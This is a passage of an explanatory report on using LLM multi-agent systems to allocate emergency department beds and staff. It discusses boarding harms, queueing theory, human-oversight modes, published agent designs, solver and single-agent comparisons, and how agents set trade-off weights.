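# LLM agents for hospital resource allocation: safety, human oversight and feasibility in emergency departments

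## How emergency departments allocate beds and staff

An emergency department (ED) is the hospital unit that receives unscheduled patients at all hours. Its staff cannot choose how many people arrive or how sick they are, so much of their work is allocating treatment spaces, heart monitors, nurses, doctors' time and, for patients who need to stay, beds on the wards. Today people, mostly nurses, make these decisions with help from tracking screens and sometimes from commercial forecasting or bed-management software. Researchers have proposed giving part of the job to groups of software agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have tested such groups in simulated hospitals. The evidence needed before such a system could advise a working department, or act in it, depends first on what the job involves.

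### From the front door to the ward

When a 74-year-old woman arrives by ambulance, feverish and short of breath, a triage nurse takes her vital signs and gives her an acuity level, usually from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), and Canadian ones use the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS). The level limits how long a patient should wait. *Crowding in real-time* (Schippers, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch hospital that grades by colour, where an orange patient should see a clinician within 10 minutes, a yellow one within 30 and a green one within 90. The level also roughly indicates how likely a patient is to be admitted. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across six New York emergency departments, 64.8% of patients at ESI level 1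 were admitted, compared with 38.6% at level 2, 16.0% at level 3 and under 2% at levels 4 and 5. Who makes the triage decision varies. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* describes a Danish department where ambulance crews make it on the road and a nurse adjusts it by telephone.

Suppose the nurse gives her a triage score of 2. The charge nurse, called the nurse in charge in English hospitals, must then find her a space, preferably one with a monitor and, since she may be infectious, a door. If none is free, another patient has to move. Singhal, Hosking and colleagues (2021), in *A Qualitative Study*, observed eight nurses in charge at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge for 21 hours. One was planning such moves in advance, working out with a colleague which patients could leave the resuscitation area if an ambulance brought in someone sicker. In the United States,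 Benjamin and Giuliano (2024), in *Work Systems Analysis of Emergency Nurse Patient Flow Management*, found nurses deciding the order in which patients get beds, who gets the few cardiac monitors and how much work each nurse is assigned. Their job titles included flow coordinator, pod lead and "bed czar". In some departments only the charge nurse assigned rooms, while in others whoever was nearby did it. These differences, and the fact that expectations were mostly unwritten, make it harder to write software that asks the right person for permission.

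An ED physician then examines her, orders tests, starts treatment and decides her disposition, meaning whether she goes home, to another hospital or to a ward. In Cambridge, the physician in charge mostly stayed with the sickest patients while the nurse in charge walked the whole department and monitored waiting times. The two roles were formally equal, but Singhal and colleagues noticed that when the two disagreed, the physician's choice prevailed.

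An ED physician usually cannot decide alone whether to admit a patient to a ward. Admission often depends on a conversation with a senior inpatient doctor, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Waiting for a bed, but not for care*. The inpatient specialty may decline the patient, ask for more tests or suggest another team, and *Clinician-Reported Consequences and Patient Outcomes in Disputed Emergency Department Admission Referrals* warns that an unresolved dispute may leave no team clearly responsible for the patient.

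A bed manager starts looking for a bed only after one has been requested. *Patterns in Duration of Emergency Department Boarding and Variation by Sociodemographic Factors* (Prucnal, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at a Boston teaching hospital of about 1,000 beds. Specially trained admitting staff follow an algorithm that gives priority to time since the bed request and looks for a bed with the right level of care and service, in a room shared with patients of the same gender or, where infection requires it, a private or negative-pressure room. Staff use their own judgement mainly at two points. An ED nurse may add priority for a clinical reason, such as dementia with a high risk of delirium, and the clinician who signs the admission order chooses between two types of ward team, one of which has more beds and so a shorter wait. Once the bed is ready, the doctor and nurse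 each give a verbal handover, someone clicks a button in the health record, and a coordinator requests transport.

General medical patients there waited an average of 21 hours between request and departure. Isolation precautions added 112 minutes, so the feverish woman would probably wait longer than a patient with the same illness and a negative swab.

### Minutes, hours and weeks

The charge nurse and the bed manager decide within minutes which bed a patient gets. They make dozens of these decisions in a shift, using the spaces available at that moment.

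Over a period of hours, the same people can change which areas are open and where staff work. Nurses in charge at Addenbrooke's moved staff from a quiet area to the front door when a queue formed, closed an area in the early hours when few staff were on duty, and asked the hospital site matron (a senior nurse who monitors capacity across the hospital) for permission to open extra space. Extra space needs extra nurses, and Singhal and colleagues describe a physician in charge who wanted to open the corridor for patients and a nurse in charge who did not, because she had nobody to staff it. Many hospitals also hold a morning bed meeting. At the three organisations in *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care*, this meeting is compulsory, and the bed manager uses the information from it to allocate ward beds. The last resort is to send ambulances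 elsewhere. In the Dutch hospital, the attending ED physician or the nurse in charge decides when to do this. Schippers and colleagues counted 310 hours of full diversion there in 2023. Peaks in arrivals accounted for 46% of diversions and slow outflow to the wards for 35%.

Managers write rosters weeks ahead, before anyone knows who will be ill or how many patients will come. If a night shift is two nurses short, the charge nurse has only bad options. Beds and staff are therefore a single resource. In *Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies for Sustaining the Hospital-Wide "One Bed" Model*, staff at a Chinese hospital that pools its beds said that a count of empty beds did not show whether a bed suited a patient. That depended on how ill the patient was, what equipment the ward had and how much work its nurses already had on that shift.

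### Crowding, boarding and the evidence of harm

Crowding means that demand exceeds what the department can treat safely and on time. Its causes are patient arrivals, slow work inside the department, and patients who cannot leave. CAEP (2026), the Canadian association of emergency physicians, agrees with several international bodies that the last of these is the main cause. It is usually called boarding, which means that an admitted patient waits in the ED because no inpatient bed is ready. Boarding is now common. HealthDay's *ED boarding time varies considerably across hospitals* (2026) reports that 53.6% of 492,135 general medical admissions in 17 American health systems boarded for at least four hours. *EDSim* (Wu, Ledingham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the median ED stay for admitted patients in Canada was 15.7 hours between April and September 2024, and that one in ten stayed more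 than 48 hours.

*Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding* (Howlett, Cameron and Wood, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of the harm from boarding. It followed 49,034 medical admissions at three English EDs. After adjustment for differences between patients, each additional four hours of boarding was associated with 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days and 8.6 more hours on the ward afterwards. Howlett and colleagues estimate one additional death for every 69 patients who board beyond four hours. An earlier study covering England, *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (Jones, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours from arrival. The widely quoted figure of 15,860 deaths linked to long waits in England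 in 2025 appears in *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026), a statement from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM). It comes from applying a ratio of this kind to national waiting figures, so it is no more reliable than that ratio.

The ratio is disputed. In *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026) pooled 20 studies and found that 10.2% of patients died in hospital after prompt admission, 4.4% in the one-hour boarding group and 21.8% in the twelve-hour group. This pattern makes no sense as cause and effect, and removing one Indian study cut the twelve-hour figure to 3.9%. The researchers conclude that their pooled numbers don't establish a threshold or a causal link. *Is a Prolonged Emergency Department Stay a Risk for Patient Safety?* cites two other studies that adjusted for crowding and found no association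 between length of ED stay and death.

Waiting times depend partly on patients' health, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of waiting on mortality. Staff admit the sickest patients quickly, which raises the death rate among those with short waits, while boarding patients die more often partly because frail people with complicated needs wait longer for a suitable bed. In the Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), the odds of dying were 7.9 times as high for people with eye complaints who stayed twelve hours as for those who stayed two. The few eye patients who stay that long probably have something else wrong with them, which is a likelier explanation than the wait itself.

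The review by Altamura and colleagues does not overturn the English cohort findings. It pooled raw death rates from different populations but did not pool the seven adjusted comparisons it found, because they differed too much. Delay probably harms admitted patients, especially older ones, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Multiplying the hours a new system saves by one death in 69 would therefore not give a reliable estimate of lives saved.

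### Why queues grow so fast

The arithmetic of boarding is on firmer ground. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, states that

L = λW

where L is the average number of people in a system, λ (lambda) the average rate at which they arrive and W the average time each one stays. It holds for any pattern of arrivals, provided the queue does not grow without end. If 6 patients an hour arrive and stay 5 hours on average, 30 are present. If 1.5 of those 6 need admission and each boards for 6 hours, boarders take up 1.5 × 6 = 9 ED beds. Cut boarding to 2 hours and they take up 3. Faster triage would leave all 9 where they are.

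The same calculation can be done with the English data. Howlett and colleagues describe an example hospital that admits 33 medical patients a day from its ED. The average patient in their data boarded for 6.2 hours, so boarding would take up between 8 and 9 of the hospital's ED beds at any moment. They also attribute 13.3 extra hours on the ward to that boarding, which across 33 patients a day would fill about 18 ward beds. If the link is causal, boarding adds to the bed shortage that causes it, and a hospital that cleared its backlog once could keep it clear with its existing beds. If instead sicker patients both board longer and stay longer, most of those 18 beds would stay full even without boarding.

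Little's law does not explain why W rises so sharply when a hospital fills up. For that, consider a ward with n beds and an average stay of S. With random arrivals and highly variable stays, the standard formula for the average wait is

wait = P × S / (n × (1 − ρ))

where ρ (rho) is occupancy and P is the chance that a new patient finds every bed full. As ρ approaches 1 the denominator shrinks towards zero, and P climbs as well. For a ward of 20 beds and an average stay of five days, the formula gives:

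| Occupancy | Admissions a day | Chance that all beds are full | Average wait for a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 | 26% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 | 55% | 33 hours |
| 95% | 3.8 | 76% | 91 hours |

The last two rows differ by one patient every five days. Restrictions on who may use which bed also lengthen waits. Splitting the ward into ten beds for men and ten for women raises the average wait at 90% occupancy from 33 hours to 80.

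As such a queue forms, real hospitals discharge people early, place patients in corridors and divert ambulances, so the delays they record are smaller. *Exploring the Ramifications of Delayed Hospital Discharges* cites one study in which a 10% rise in hospital occupancy was associated with 18 more minutes in the ED, and another in which regular bed crises became more likely from 90% occupancy upwards. The first figure is an average, so it does not show that delays grow faster as occupancy gets higher.

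An allocation system shortens the average wait if it fills empty beds sooner or matches patients to beds with less waste. If it only reorders the queue, without regard to how long each patient will stay, some patients wait less and others wait longer, but the average stays the same.

### A bed given is a bed withheld

Which patient waits for a bed is a medical question. *Combining machine learning and optimization for the operational patient-bed assignment problem* gives a small example in which a hospital holds a bed for a man with a planned admission on Friday, while a woman admitted as an emergency waits in an overflow area until another bed opens on Saturday. She waits because the hospital kept its commitment to him, not because anyone decided that she should. In *Workforce impact of emergency department boarding*, a clinician describes patients having heart attacks who sat without a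 monitor because boarders occupied the beds, and the "game of musical chairs" needed to get them onto one.

Keeping admitted patients in the ED may also affect people who are still waiting for an ambulance. Howlett and colleagues estimate that in a typical 25-bed ED, five more medical boarders are associated with ambulance responses 7.9 minutes slower for Category 2 calls, which include suspected strokes and heart attacks, and 51.9 minutes slower for the less urgent Category 3. A bed manager who leaves five patients in the ED overnight can see them on a screen, but not the people waiting at home for ambulances. Any fair test of an allocation system has to include those people as well as the patients on the screen.

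### Language models, agents and four modes of use

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, which enables it to answer questions, summarise notes and write plans. An agent is an LLM that repeatedly reads the state of a system, chooses a step and uses software tools to carry it out. In a multi-agent system, several agents with separate roles, such as tracking ward beds or staffing, exchange messages before they reach a decision.

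Hospital research also uses LLM agents to simulate emergency departments. In EDSim, a simulator that Wu and colleagues built at the University of Calgary, agents play the patients, nurses and physicians of an imaginary ED so that managers can test changes on it. Its builders do not intend the models to triage or diagnose real people, and an agent's convincing imitation of a charge nurse does not show that it can do the job.

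Strong results on diagnostic cases also do not establish that a system can allocate beds well, because each case involves only one patient and does not test how the system weighs that patient's need for a bed against another's.

The evidence an allocation system would need depends on how its output is used, and there are four broad modes. In silent mode, the system runs on live data and records its choices, but nobody who could act on them sees them. In advisory mode, it recommends a bed, such as the next side room on the respiratory ward for a woman with a fever, and the bed manager books it herself if she agrees. In approval mode, the system prepares the booking and makes it once a named person approves. In autonomous mode, it books the bed without asking, within limits the hospital has already set, and the charge nurse finds out afterwards.

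## How an LLM multi-agent system would reach an allocation

### One decision cycle

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Clinical Workflows* (Yao and Yu, 2026) describes multi-agent systems that use tools connected to health records and operate under logged safety checks. Such a system for bed allocation would repeat a cycle of reading, summarising, proposing, checking, recommending and logging. The hypothetical case below follows one cycle in advisory mode. It is 2 a.m., and four admitted patients are waiting in the ED.

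| Patient | Acuity level | Hours since bed request | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 74, fever and breathlessness | 2 | 5 | Isolation |
| Man, 58, chest pain | 2 | 2 | Cardiac monitor |
| Woman, 81, dementia and a urinary infection | 3 | 11 | Any ward bed |
| Woman, 45, infected leg | 3 | 8 | Any ward bed |

Two beds are free, neither with a cardiac monitor. One is on the respiratory ward, which has enough nurses, in a side room where a patient can be isolated. The other is in a four-bed women's bay on a 25-bed medical ward. That ward has 24 patients and three nurses tonight instead of four. The hospital allows at most eight patients per nurse, so the ward cannot fill the bay bed until a fourth nurse arrives.

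The system starts by reading the bed board, the triage notes and the roster through software tools. Much of this information is in coded fields, such as a bed marked clean or a nurse marked absent. A language model helps most with the triage notes, which are free text. According to the note for the woman with fever, her husband had influenza last week and her swab is at the laboratory, but nobody has ticked the isolation box. The model can infer that she needs her own room until the result comes back.

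Next it writes a state summary, which is a short list of patients, needs, beds and staff, with the time it read each item. The agents work from this summary, so if it leaves out the husband's influenza, none of them can take that into account.

The role agents are often the same model with different instructions and tools. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) sketches an ED version in which one agent scores each patient's risk and another decides the order of scans, laboratory tests and bed assignment. In the example, a triage agent ranks the two level 2 patients first. A beds agent finds that neither free bed suits the man with chest pain, and proposes the side room for the woman with fever and the bay for the woman with dementia. A staffing agent finds that the surgical ward has four nurses for 22 patients and could lend one. A coordinator agent combines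 these messages into a plan.

Ordinary code then checks the plan against the hard constraints, which no allocation may break. Without the loan, the medical ward would have 25 patients for three nurses, or 8.3 each, and the code would reject the plan. With the loan, the medical ward has 6.3 patients per nurse and the surgical ward 7.3, so the plan passes.

The system now recommends that the bed manager book the side room for the woman with fever, and book the bay bed for the woman with dementia if the site matron agrees to move a nurse. The man with chest pain stays on his monitor in the ED, and the woman with the infected leg keeps waiting. In approval mode, the system would also prepare both bookings. In autonomous mode, it could book the side room at once, but moving a nurse would still need the matron's agreement unless the hospital had authorised the system to move staff.

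The system logs the records it read, the agents' messages, the check results and the bed manager's decision. If she gives the bay bed to someone else, her reason may be the most useful entry in the log. The cycle starts again when a timer runs out or something changes, such as a cleaner finishing a room.

### Three ways to divide the work

In that example, LLM agents chose the allocation and code only checked it. The closest test of this arrangement is *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), in which ChatGPT 5.4 scheduled 1,400 new patients on three treatment machines over 260 simulated days. The model had no solver (optimisation software that searches for the best allocation under stated rules) and could not run code. Each day it received the rules, the current calendar and the new patients, and wrote a complete schedule.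 A separate program then checked every rule, such as the minimum of six hours between sessions for patients treated twice a day. The schedules in the final evaluation broke none of the rules.

The researchers needed several rounds of prompt writing to reach this result. With early prompts, the model left patients unscheduled even when there was room for them, and it applied a rule inconsistently if the prompt stated it only once, so the researchers repeated the important rules. They rejected any output that failed the checker, so the clean record reflects the model and the checker together. Radiotherapy is also much more predictable than emergency care. Its treatment lengths are known in advance, and the simulation left out cancellations, machine breakdowns and emergency additions, while an ED bed manager spends most of the night handling similar disruptions.

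Code can check an LLM's allocation against every hard constraint, but it can't show whether a better allocation existed unless a solver also solves the same problem. The model's written reasons are weak evidence too. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that such reasons need not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

An alternative is to let the LLM read the text and leave the choice to a solver. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) takes this approach to staff schedules: values extracted from a written description go into fixed templates, which build the mathematical model. For beds, let x_pb equal 1 if patient p gets bed b and 0 if not, and let w_p be the patient's priority score. The solver maximises the total

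Σ w_p × x_pb

under the conditions that each patient gets at most one bed, each bed takes at most one patient, x_pb is 0 wherever the bed is unsuitable, and no ward exceeds eight patients per nurse.

Suppose the priority score is the number of hours since the bed request, doubled for patients at level 2. The doubling is arbitrary, and how a hospital should set the weights is a separate problem. The woman with fever scores 10, the man with chest pain 4, the woman with dementia 11 and the woman with the infected leg 8. If the surgical nurse moves, the best plan puts the woman with fever in the side room and the woman with dementia in the bay, for a total of 21 points. Giving the beds to the two women who don't need isolation would total 19.

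If the matron refuses to move the nurse, the bay bed stays closed and the same formula gives the side room to the woman with dementia, by 11 points to 10. The woman who may have influenza stays in a crowded ED. Most hospitals would object, and could add a rule that reserves side rooms for infectious patients while any are waiting. Anyone who can read the scores can find this flaw before the system runs, but it would be much harder to find in a page of messages between agents.

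With this division, staff can compare each extracted value with the note it came from, and the solver can prove that its plan is the best for those values, but it cannot detect a wrong value. If the LLM misses the husband's influenza, the solver treats the woman with fever as eligible for the bay. Both ways of placing her and the woman with dementia then score 21, so the solver may put the woman with fever beside three other patients.

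The most cautious division of work uses the LLM only to explain the solver's answer. The allocation is the same with the LLM switched off, and staff can test an explanation by running the solver again. If the bed manager asks why the woman with the infected leg didn't get the bay bed, staff can rerun the solver with that choice forced and see that the best total falls from 21 to 19. A bad explanation can still persuade the bed manager to approve a bad plan. A larger drawback is that the solver uses only coded fields, so the influenza in the triage note has no effect until a nurse ticks the box for it.

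### What the published systems contain

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found the research concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings. Four published designs come close to hospital allocation and use the word "agent", but none reports a test in which an LLM decides which patient gets which bed.

The design with the most striking results, from *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (Zhang, Hadfi and Ito, 2026), does not use an LLM. It gives each hospital department a neural network that learns by trial and error in a simulation. Each network takes five numbers as input, including its department's occupancy and queue, along with a running average of neighbouring departments' recent actions. It can speed up discharges by up to 15% and set the share of incoming patients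 that the department accepts, from none to all. The design is "physics-informed" in that its map of departments and their capacities comes from queueing theory. A filter blocks transfers that have no precedent in past records. The paper mentions LLM agents only under future work, as a way to simulate staff under stress.

The Kyoto researchers based their simulation on about 60,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, and raised demand by 25%. Over 4,000 simulated hours, total delay was 2,081 hours with the cooperating networks, 43,149 with a simple threshold rule and 117,478 with no intervention. When the networks did not share information, total delay was 2,790 hours if they kept some randomness in their choices and 463,039 if they always took the action they rated best.

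The gap between the cooperating networks and the threshold rule is weak evidence about the value of coordination. The rule could speed up discharges by the same 15% but hardly ever did (0.4% on average), and the paper does not describe it as having any control over admissions. When the researchers removed that control from their own system, its delay rose to 226,231 hours, far worse than in the hospital with no intervention. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting admissions. An ED cannot turn away three-quarters of its arrivals, and the paper gives no separate waiting time for the patients held back. The system also sets rates for whole departments, so it would not help decide among the four patients in the example.

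Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, do use an LLM, though for a crowded Indian outpatient clinic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reads a patient's symptoms, vital signs and history and gives one of four urgency grades. Fixed formulas do the rest. The order of the queue, for example, depends on

priority = 0.45U + 0.20A + 0.20W + 0.15L

where U is the urgency grade, A a finer acuity score, W the time waited and L a bonus for doctors with lighter workloads. Every five minutes the system recalculates the order and looks for patients who have got worse.

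The researchers simulated a six-hour session with 368 invented patients and six doctors, 30 times over. A statistical stand-in replaced the LLM in these runs, so the results mostly test the formulas. Average waits in minutes were:

| Urgency grade | Order of arrival | Fixed triage rule | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 36.1 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| High | 31.8 | 1.1 | 52.2 |
| Medium | 32.5 | 9.0 | 102.2 |
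| Low | 33.8 | 86.0 | 142.4 |
| All patients | 33.1 | 41.7 | 77.0 |

The rows cover different groups of patients, because the proposed system upgraded so many that its critical group had 25 members instead of 13 and its high group 178 instead of 36. Gupta and colleagues argue that the longer waits are a trade-off for finding hidden urgency. That might be true in a real clinic, but the simulation can't show it, because its patients get worse at random and the researchers wrote the 120 medical histories so that mild symptoms would hide a danger. With nearly half the queue graded "high", the grade does little to decide who goes next. When reassessment and medical histories were both switched off, the average wait was 28.0 minutes.

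They also ran the real LLM once on all 368 patients, for $1.58. Its grade matched the assigned one for 69.0% of the 248 patients without a history and was less urgent for 24.6%.

In *MedScrubCrew* (2025), from Howard University, LLM agents play a triage nurse, a primary care provider and a logistics officer, and write profiles of what patients need and what providers offer. A separate model built from decision trees predicts acuity, with an average error of about half a level. The Gale-Shapley algorithm matches patients to providers. Each patient applies to the provider who suits them best, each provider keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, and rejected patients apply to their next choice. This repeats until the matching is stable, meaning that no patient and provider would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

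Stable matching suits appointments, where both sides have preferences. Beds have no preferences, so the hospital would have to invent a ranking of patients for each bed, and a stable result may not minimise waiting or harm. The paper's evaluation does not address these problems and reports no waiting times. An LLM judged whether the agents' answers were relevant and complete, and a separate check covered whether they used the right tools. The best of six models averaged about 0.71 out of 1, and every model encountered errors when calling the tools for the logistics matching step.

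The fourth design is a catalogue of agent roles for hospital software, written by three executives and engineers at Instil-it, a company in Hyderabad. In Dhar, Singh and Manikonda's *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026), a conventional decision-tree model scores triage risk, LLMs handle conversation and planning, and fixed rules assign every task a risk tier. Triage is closest to the explain-only division, since an LLM may explain the risk score but does not produce it. The paper does not describe how any agent would choose a bed.

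Its risk tiers do affect who checks the choice. A bed assignment is medium risk, or high if it has missed its time target, while any task belonging to the ED is at least high risk. High-risk tasks go to a person for review, but medium-risk tasks that are on time don't need one. If the bed assignment for the woman with fever is on time, a person would therefore have to review it if the software files it under the ED, but not if it files it under the ward. Dhar and colleagues report an average saving of about 11 minutes per bed assignment, but they calculated it from synthetic records that already contained one duration with AI and one without.

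### Several agents, one agent or none

A hospital that wants an LLM in the cycle still has to decide whether to use several. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, February 2026) measured what an agent system adds to its underlying model. It compared OpenManus, an open-source agent system that can browse the web and run code, with Llama-4, the model OpenManus runs on.

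| Test | Llama-4 alone | OpenManus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated diagnostic interviews: accuracy | 51.4% | 60.3% |
| Tokens per case | 14,576 | 168,957 |
| Seconds per case | 32.2 | 68.9 |
| Hard medical exam questions: accuracy | 23.2% | 30.3% |
| Tokens per question | 276 | 29,150 |
| Seconds per question | 0.08 | 20.0 |

A token is a word or part of a word, and providers usually charge by the token. The interview figures are for the best of three versions of OpenManus. The plain version scored 48.1%, below the model alone, and the best version's nine-point gain was not statistically significant. The gain on exam questions was significant, but it took about a hundred times as many tokens. Current models are much stronger than Llama-4, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The extra cost of agents is more likely to persist, because the model has to read and write more text at each step.

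An extra half-minute hardly matters when patients wait hours for a bed, but token use might. If a system used as many tokens on each of 30 patients as OpenManus did on an interview, and repeated the work every five minutes, it would use about 61 million tokens an hour.

Liu and colleagues did not test allocation. As in other diagnostic tests, each case had one patient, so no beds filled up while the system was working and no staffing limit applied. The study also did not include a solver or a priority rule, which would make little sense for diagnosis but are the obvious alternatives for allocating beds.

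Broader comparisons are less favourable to multi-agent systems. *PACE* (2026), which collects comparisons from earlier studies, found that multi-agent systems were about three percentage points worse on average than a single pass by one model, and did better in 37% of 358 comparisons. Against one model that answers several times and pools its answers, they did better in 24% of 360. Results varied by type of task. One study in the collection found gains in financial research that agents could split up and do in parallel, and losses in software and planning tasks where each step depended on the one before.

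Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason. Under the data processing inequality, a summary cannot contain more information about the original records than the records do. Each handoff between agents can therefore lose information but never add any. If one agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given, several agents with the same total token budget cannot do better. Their experiments with three model families were consistent with this on questions that require combining several facts.

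The argument's weak point is its assumption that a single agent makes perfect use of all its input. Models often overlook things in long inputs, and Tran and Kiela predict that several agents become competitive when that happens. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off between the errors one agent makes as its task gets longer and the errors that handoffs introduce. It measured both on a task of reconciling financial ledgers and used them to calculate the task length at which splitting the work should start to reduce errors. A hospital could measure both kinds of error on its own records.

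Bed allocation includes both independent and interdependent tasks. Separate agents can read thirty triage notes in parallel, because each note can be checked for isolation needs without the others. The bed choices are interdependent, because giving a bed to one patient changes the options for the rest. A sensible design might therefore use several agents to read the notes and one to assign the beds. The example's triage, beds and staffing agents instead divide the choice itself, which seems least likely to benefit from being split.

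Adding an agent to criticise the plan may not help either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested older models on planning tasks in five domains, including assigning hospital patients to beds under isolation rules when some beds were dirty or blocked. Across the domains, agents acting one step at a time solved at most 40% of the solvable tasks. When a critic reviewed each action before it happened, 66% of attempts ended in a forbidden action, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic was the same model reading the same history, so it tended to miss the same things. The researchers recommend a formal checker that stops forbidden actions before they happen, like the code that rejected the first plan in the example.

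If a solver has proved its plan optimal, no LLM can beat it on the same inputs and objective. For a few dozen patients and beds, with fixed scores and simple rules, a solver can usually find and prove the best plan in well under a second. An LLM can do better only by using information missing from the solver's inputs or serving a goal missing from its objective. Both happen in hospitals, where much of what matters is in notes or not written down at all. Supporters of LLM scheduling also point to flexibility. In the radiotherapy study, a new instruction to keep patients on the same machine cut switches between machines from 52.4% to 9.4% of consecutive treatments, without anyone rewriting a mathematical model.

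That study is also the only one here that compares an LLM's choices with a solver's. In a replay of six weeks of real appointments, Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins found that both the LLM and the optimisation methods scheduled all the work without overtime. The LLM's schedules had 50.8% to 77.1% less idle time between appointments than the clinic's own. The researchers did not fully tune the solver or check whether its schedules were optimal, and do not claim that either method is better.

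A simple priority rule can be hard to improve on. It takes patients in order of acuity, breaks ties by waiting time, and gives each patient the first suitable bed. In the example, this puts the woman with fever in the side room and the woman with dementia in the bay, as the solver does. If the matron keeps her nurse, the rule still gives the side room to the woman with fever, which is arguably better than the solver's choice.

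The rule fails when the first patient in line could use either bed but takes the one that a patient further back needs. If the woman with dementia had been at level 2, her longer wait would have put her first, and she might have taken the only room suitable for isolation. Adding "fill side rooms last" to the rule prevents this. LLM agents would have to outperform both this two-line rule and a solver that uses an LLM only to read the notes, on the same patients and beds. None of these studies includes that comparison.

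## Setting the balance between waiting time, workload and cost

In the 2 a.m. example, doubling the hours waited by level 2 patients still left the woman with fever one point short of the side room, the only bed open. Multiplying by 2.5 would have given it to her. The multiplier sets how much an hour of waiting matters for one kind of patient compared with another, and someone has to choose it because the mathematics doesn't favour 2 over 2.5. When LLM agents pick the allocation themselves, each decision still implies some balance between patients, staff and money, but nobody can look that balance up.

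In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM agents can supply such numbers. Their two experiments concern appointment times and opening hours rather than individual beds, but the problem is the same.

### Why an allocation needs an objective

Their ED experiment concerns a minor injuries unit, a separate area for patients with less urgent problems. Longer opening hours shorten waits but need more staff. Suppose option A has an average wait of 90 minutes and opens the unit 60 hours a week, while option B has an average wait of 94 minutes and opens it 48 hours a week. An option is nondominated if no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A and B are both nondominated, because A has the shorter wait and B needs less staff time. Software can discard dominated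 options automatically, but choosing between A and B requires a judgement about whether the shorter wait matters more than the saving in staff time.

The usual way to express that judgement is a weighted sum. Boresta and colleagues first put both measures on a common scale:

w = (wait − 85) / 15

c = (hours − 21) / 63

A wait of 85 minutes becomes 0 and one of 100 minutes becomes 1, while 21 opening hours become 0 and 84 become 1. The best option is then the one with the lowest

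score = k × w + (1 − k) × c

where k is the weight on waiting, between 0 and 1. Option A has w = 0.33 and c = 0.62, and option B has w = 0.60 and c = 0.43. A is therefore 0.27 better on waiting and 0.19 worse on hours, and it wins when k is above about 0.42.

The same comparison is easier for managers to judge and debate in minutes and hours. A cuts the average wait by 4 minutes but needs 12 more opening hours a week, so A is better if each minute cut from the average wait is worth more than three opening hours a week. The weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale used. If the waiting scale ran from 85 to 115 minutes, the threshold would rise to 0.59, and a weight of 0.5 would favour B instead of A.

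Even the waiting figure involves a judgement, because it is the unweighted average of the mean waits of eight patient groups. An extra minute in the mean wait of the most urgent group counts the same as an extra minute for the least urgent, however many patients each group has.

A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose one plan gives 88 minutes and 70 hours, another 92 minutes and 40 hours, and a third 90.5 minutes and 56 hours. The third is nondominated, but the halfway point between the other two (90 minutes and 55 hours) beats it on both measures, so one of those two scores better whatever the weight. Of the eleven nondominated opening plans in the ED experiment, four could not win under any fixed weight.

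### Weights from a discussion between agents

The outpatient experiment asked agents for weights directly. It used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that runs on local hardware, in three roles: an intake agent representing patients, a provider agent representing the doctor, and a scheduler agent representing operations. Each agent rated the importance of patient waiting, the doctor's idle time, and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers divided each agent's scores by their total to get weights. They invented ten clinics and presented each in its normal state, with longer waits, and with more overtime. In a fourth condition, the agents saw no clinic description.

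The agents' first answers were sensible. In all 12 combinations of agent and condition, the agent gave more weight to its own role's concern than the other two agents did. The agents' scores for waiting also rose by 0.6 points on average when the displayed wait rose by 25 to 40 minutes, and their scores for overtime rose by 2.5 points when the clinic was running late.

The agents then revised their scores over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's scores, and in another they also exchanged short reasons and objections. For comparison, a fixed, non-LLM formula moved every score 35% of the way towards the group average each round. The table shows the number of combinations in which an agent still clearly favoured its own role's concern.

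| Stage | Clearly favoured | No clear difference | Clearly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After plain averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging always keeps all 12 because it narrows the gaps between agents without changing their order. Its result shows that the agents could move closer together without losing their role differences, but it is not evidence of good judgement.

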